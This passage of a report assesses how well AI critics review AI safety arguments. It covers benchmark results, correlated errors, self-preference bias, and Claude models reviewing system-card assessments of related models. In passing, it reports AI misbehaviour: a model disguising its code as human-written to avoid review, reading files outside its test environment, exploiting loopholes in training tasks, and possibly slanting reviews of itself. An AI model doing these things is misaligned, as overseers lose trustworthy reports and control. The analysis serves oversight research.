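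Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched one another's 53% of the time, close to chance. After discussion, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. To get clearer cases, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

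On these pairs, other researchers agreed with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Every model except Fable 5 scored within the range expected from guessing. The human figure is an estimate because often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

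Even Fable 5's result may be partly luck. With 92 pairs, the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard error of about five percentage points. If all 19 models in the main comparison guessed independently, the highest score would be nearly 60% on average. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

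The models had difficulty partly because they often focused on how well a proposal answered the original question when both proposals answered the same one, even though the instructions told them not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of this kind. On the 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, which is one reason Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human experts. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, Fable 5 chose the experts' favourite in only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs.

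Swapping the order of the two proposals also shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Showing them examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others, and some simply worked out which techniques particular researchers liked. Anyone who asks an AI critic to compare two safety arguments should therefore ask in both orders and distrust a verdict that changes.

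The test measures agreement with a researcher, not whether a proposal would succeed, and the experts might be wrong. They had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals alone, or six minutes per proposal, and another hour to discuss them. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that these were not enough resources for a considered opinion. The DeepMind reviewers spent months on a single argument. A fairer test of an AI critic would give both people and models much more time and the documents they need to check the details.

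Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a model's overall verdict. Claude Opus 5 led the August index for conceptual reasoning but scored near chance on *TASTE*. The two tests are scored too differently to compare directly, but a model can evidently be good at rating individual objections and poor at predicting which of two whole proposals experts will prefer.

### When an experiment can settle the question

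Models do much better when they can find out whether they were right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose experiments, a separate AI agent coded and ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Sherburn compared each model with the best human expert attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' score in less than half the computing time, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the *TASTE* comparison, which may explain part of the difference, but feedback probably matters too. In Sherburn's test, the model could learn from the bad results of its bad ideas, whereas a model choosing between two written proposals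 gets no such feedback.

Reviewers can use this strength by turning some of their doubts into experiments. An AI critic's opinion on whether DeepMind's tests reflect real use is worth little on its own. The critic would be more useful if it designed a version of the tests in which Gemini has the tools, memory and information it would have at work, and DeepMind then ran it. If Gemini still failed, the case for Premise 2 would be stronger, and if it passed, the reviewers would have a defeater based on a test result rather than the critic's opinion. People would still have to argue about how much harm is acceptable and whether an accident like CrowdStrike's is a fair comparison, because experiments of this kind can't settle those questions.

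## When the critic resembles the system under review

An AI critic can be good at finding flaws and still add little to a review, because it may miss the same flaws as the other reviewers, human or machine. These shared errors are a particular problem for safety arguments about AI systems, where a language model may have helped write the argument, a related model may have gathered the evidence, and the critic may come from the same family as both.

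### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose a safety argument contains 1,000 flaws, and a human reviewer and an AI critic each miss 30% of them. If their misses are independent, the critic misses 30% of the 300 flaws the human missed, so both miss 90 flaws, or 9% of the total.

Now suppose their misses have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they miss exactly the same flaws. For two reviewers with the same miss rate p and a correlation of ρ, the share of flaws that escapes both is:

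p² + ρ × p × (1 − p) = 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195

More than twice as many flaws escape, although neither reviewer has become any worse at the job.

| Correlation | Flaws the human misses | Of these, the critic catches | Flaws that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 210 | 90 (9%) |
| 0.5 | 300 | 105 | 195 (19.5%) |
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 300 (30%) |

With a correlation of 0.5, the critic catches 70% of all flaws but only 35% of those the human missed, which are the ones it is meant to find. Testing the critic alone would give 70% in every row.

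The same calculation applies to a critic and the model that helped write the argument. A model that drafts an argument can fix the flaws it detects, so the remaining flaws are mostly ones it missed. A critic that is a copy of that model may well miss them too. The two copies will not miss exactly the same flaws, because a model's answers vary between runs and looking for flaws is a different task from writing. But a critic that catches 70% of the flaws in other people's arguments could do much worse on an argument drafted by a copy of itself.

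A weaker critic can therefore be the better choice. If it misses 40% of flaws, independently of the human, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, compared with 19.5% for the human and the stronger critic, whose misses correlate with the human's.

Adding more critics helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the errors of ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. It estimated that the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5. At the same average correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons between systems, one looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges'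 shared errors.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models that are usually right will agree on most questions for that reason alone, so researchers have to separate shared errors from shared accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) does this with a measure that, much like Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. For example, if two models each answered 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly and their errors were unrelated, they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 3 = 65.3% of the time. If they actually agreed 80% of the time, their similarity would be (0.800 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

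Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty explains little of the trend.

The researchers also had nine models mark the answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held when the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% compared with 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions). We would expect this pattern if judges accept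 answers based on false beliefs they share. A critic with a false belief would not object to a safety argument that relied on it.

Using a critic from a different developer reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and also between more accurate models. The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may prefer those. Two accurate models could therefore make the same mistake because it is plausible, in which case a careful person might make it too.

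*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and a different kind of judge scored texts against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one judge of the other kind, even with more reasoning effort. Errors were measured against human raters' scores, so disagreement among the raters may explain some of the overlap. It may also arise because both kinds of judge read the criteria too literally or learned similar habits in training.

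All this evidence comes from exam questions and grading. None of these studies measured how often a human and an AI critic miss the same flaw in a safety argument, so the 0.5 in the worked example is only an illustration. Shared errors between models also don't show that people make the same ones. An AI critic can be valuable if it misses different flaws than the human reviewers do, even if every other model misses the same flaws it does. That advantage may shrink, though. Goel and colleagues cite work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

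### Preference for familiar work

A critic model may also judge text too favourably if it or a closely related model wrote it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Panickssery and others in which leading models could recognise their own outputs and favoured them. The better a model recognised its own outputs, the more strongly it favoured them.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that marking against specific criteria does not remove this self-preference. On coding tasks and medical questions, the preference grew with the length of the output, perhaps because long outputs are harder to evaluate. On coding tasks, it was especially strong for outputs the judge recognised as its own. Both findings are a concern for safety arguments, because these are long and a model may have drafted them in its own recognisable style.

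However, much of the measured self-preference may come from uncertainty about which answer is better. An uncertain judge will sometimes pick its own answer by mistake, but it will also make mistakes in favour of other models. Suppose it wrongly prefers its own answer in 30 of 100 hard cases, and a similar answer by another model in 27. Only the extra three suggest a preference for itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applied a correction of this kind to four well-known studies. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they had measured, and half of the experiments that had reported it lost statistical significance, though some evidence of bias remained.

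Anthropic has tested whether its Claude models grade more leniently when told that Claude produced the work. It asks a model to grade records of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading a user, and says that either Claude or another developer's model produced them. The records are the same each time, so any difference in score comes from what the model was told. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), which reports the model's pre-release tests, found no significant bias. The *System Card* for its successor, Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), found that the model was more lenient when told the record was Claude's, but by only 0.1 points out of 10.

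This is reassuring about the effect of labels but gives little evidence about whether the critic recognises its own model family's style. A critic that did, and favoured that style, would favour the record under either label, so the comparison would not detect the bias. The comparison would also not detect shared errors, because a model can be impartial about who wrote an argument and still miss the same errors as related models.

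### A stake in the verdict

A model that reviews a safety argument about itself could have a stake in the result, because the verdict may affect whether its developer releases, restricts or retrains it. A developer that relies on the model's approval also assumes the model is trustworthy, when the argument is supposed to establish how far people can trust it. An earlier model is a somewhat better reviewer, but similar training may have given it similar unwanted aims.

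A model can have a stake in a review without having a hidden plan. If it is intent on finishing a task, it may treat review as an obstacle. Anthropic's June card describes Claude trying to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. There is no evidence that the models in the reviews described below slanted their verdicts for such reasons. But a model that hid its aims well would leave no such evidence, so its approval is not independent support even if its record is clean.

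### When Claude reviewed the assessment of Claude

Anthropic has repeatedly asked one Claude model to check a draft assessment of another, and the June and September cards each include such a review. In June, Claude Mythos Preview reviewed the alignment section of the Mythos 5 card, which covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The reviewer could read many of Anthropic's internal discussions and direct other agents to help. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with those discussions and look for material misrepresentations and missing concerns.

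Mythos Preview judged the draft fair. It added that the section did not describe every problem Anthropic had fixed during development, that commercial secrecy limited the detail in a few places, and that Anthropic had expected some of the regressions as side effects of other improvements. It also mistakenly described the document as an assessment of "my alignment properties", although it was about a different model. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable but slightly warmer than the reviewer's own list of candidate concerns seemed to merit.

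The request itself may have encouraged that warmth. It said that Anthropic wanted the draft to be "a broadly accurate summary" and asked for an opinion suitable for publication. The experiments on sycophancy showed that models tend to respond more favourably when the user reveals what they hope to hear. Asking the model in a separate conversation for the best case against the draft would have provided a useful comparison.

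Anthropic also discovered that unless the reviewing model was told to avoid its own previous reviews, it found them in the internal records and wrote something very similar. Two such reviews would look like independent confirmation but provide little more evidence than one.

In the September card, Mythos 5 reviewed the draft assessment of Mythos 5.1 on almost the same instructions. It called the draft "accurate and unusually candid" and reported that the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its reservations were about what Anthropic had selected for inclusion, and Anthropic replied to each:

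| Reservation | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff had grouped an incident in which the model read files outside its test environment with two other observations, which the card covered only in aggregate | Describing the other two requires an outside party's approval, and neither is as concerning as the published incident |
| The draft left out a borderline result on sensitive content | The result was within the range of random variation |
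| The list of the tests' blind spots was incomplete, for example on rare but serious behaviours | Some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise, which is a limit of such tests in general |

These are useful objections, and an outsider with only the card could not have raised the one about the grouped incidents. But the reviewer's task was to check whether the draft matched what Anthropic's staff already knew. If the staff had overlooked a problem, the draft would have matched the internal discussions and the review would have missed it too. The same card reports that outside evaluators, not Anthropic's internal tests, caught several recent incidents.

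Some facts appear in neither the argument nor its supporting evidence until somebody looks for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors' exchanges for eleven months. A critic could reread a safety argument without learning that a safeguard it mentions was off for some users. To find out, it would need access to the logs or a person who thought to check them.

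The evidence in these cards also depends partly on Claude. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in training, and a Claude-based investigator to look for differences between the model's internal activity and its words. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects to an earlier card partly on the grounds that if most of the evaluators come from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's use of Claude Opus 4.6 for debugging during that model's own evaluation.

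An older model from the same family has less stake in the result of a review, but it may also be a less capable reviewer. Anthropic used older models to check some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks, and they missed loopholes that Mythos 5.1 later exploited. About half of the computer-use tasks turned out to reward cheating or allow it. Anthropic then found that weaker models could detect more of these loopholes when given much more computing time and better instructions. A developer that asks an older model to review a safety argument should therefore give it far more time than a quick reading would take.

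### What answered objections prove

As with the engineering safety cases, a long list of answered objections can give false reassurance, because the number of flaws that remain depends on the critic's detection rate, which readers can't infer from the list. Suppose a critic finds 20 real flaws and the developer fixes them all. If the critic catches 70% of flaws, about nine remain. If it catches only 35% because its blind spots match the author's, about 37 remain, even though the list looks just as thorough.

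*Notes on Claude 4 System Card* argues that a long list of audit findings can also leave reviewers no time to look for problems that are harder to find. In its example, an outside assessment of an early version of Claude Opus 4 easily found cases where the model deferred too much to its instructions, and that explanation could then have hidden other causes of the same behaviour. The argument rests on one reader's experience rather than on measurement.

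Answering objections can still improve an argument. An internal stress-testing team and METR reviewed Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report*, and Anthropic edited the text in response, mainly to clarify the situation rather than to introduce new safeguards. Readers can judge an argument much better by assessing each such change than by counting the objections answered.

### Safeguards and what they would catch

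Four precautions address different parts of the problem:

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What could still escape | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critic from another developer | Blind spots and preferences particular to one family of models | Errors that models from different developers share | Comparisons on exam questions and grading |
| A human review written first | Doubts that people would drop after reading the critic's list | Flaws that neither notices | Indirect: an experiment on how AI agents influence analysts |
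| Known flaws planted in the argument | A low detection rate, and misses that the critic shares with people | Kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant | OpenAI's tests with flawed summaries; advice from research on AI judges |
| A record of how each objection was resolved | Objections that the developer dropped or answered badly | Flaws that nobody raised | Used in practice, without a comparison group |

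Using another developer's model as the critic is harder in practice because few companies would want to give a rival's model their internal discussions. Mythos 5 could compare the draft with such discussions because Anthropic controls both the model and the material. An independent reviewer might be able to run the other developer's model instead. METR has already received confidential material for a review, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

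Writing the human review first protects the independence that the calculation depends on. If people read the critic's list before forming their own view, they may look where it points and overlook what it leaves out, which raises the correlation between their misses. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent. For each key decision, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts mostly went along with the agent, and few later named it as a reason for their choice. The experiment covered judgement calls where neither option was wrong, and it did not test whether deciding first would have helped. But the result suggests that reviewers cannot simply read the AI's opinion and then discount it, since they may not realise how much it influenced them.

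Planting known flaws is the most informative safeguard because it measures both the critic's ability and its independence from the human reviewer. Suppose a developer hides 40 flaws in copies of an argument, and the human and the critic each miss 12, including eight that both miss. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same flaw only 3.6 times on average. The estimated correlation between their misses is (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21 = 0.52. The critic catches only four of the 12 flaws the human missed, so it adds much less than its 70% overall detection rate suggests. With only 40 flaws, the correlation estimate is rough.

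Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar method for AI judges, which uses a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and identify shared mistakes before choosing how to combine the judges' votes. They studied judges that compare systems, so their results do not show how well the method works for safety arguments. The planted flaws would also have to resemble real ones. If the critic's own model family writes them, the family will probably recognise them, and the test will overstate the critic's ability. People who have investigated past failures would be better suited to writing them.

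A record of objections works best if outsiders can see it. Anthropic's September card prints the reviewer's reservations alongside the company's replies, so readers can judge, for example, whether an outside party's approval justifies leaving out two observations. METR (2026) published both its original review of an Anthropic risk report and an updated one, and directs readers to the original for its view of the report as first received. Keeping both versions stops later corrections from hiding the original problems. But Mythos Preview copied its earlier reviews when it could, so a new AI critic should see the record only after writing its own objections.

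### Why use a related critic at all

Even a critic with a correlation of 0.5 would be worth having. In the worked example, it cuts the share of undetected flaws by about a third, from 30% to 19.5%, and the alternative is often no second reviewer. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took six people three months. Anthropic published the cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months apart, so a review of Mythos 5 that took as long would have ended after Mythos 5.1 was released.

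Human reviewers are not independent either. They may have trained in the same field as the author, read the same papers and accepted the same assumptions, and a developer's own staff have an interest in the release. Goel and colleagues compare the favouritism of AI judges to findings that recruiters prefer candidates with knowledge and traits like their own. Replacing a model with a person changes the likely blind spots, but the person may still share the author's.

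A critic's objections can also be useful to people who don't trust the critic. Anthropic could check Mythos 5's point that its staff had grouped the published incident with two others, and its reply confirmed that the other two existed. Readers cannot check the same model's opinion that the draft was candid, because they cannot see the internal discussions. A developer can therefore act on a related critic's objections once it has checked them, while giving the critic's approval almost no weight in the safety argument.
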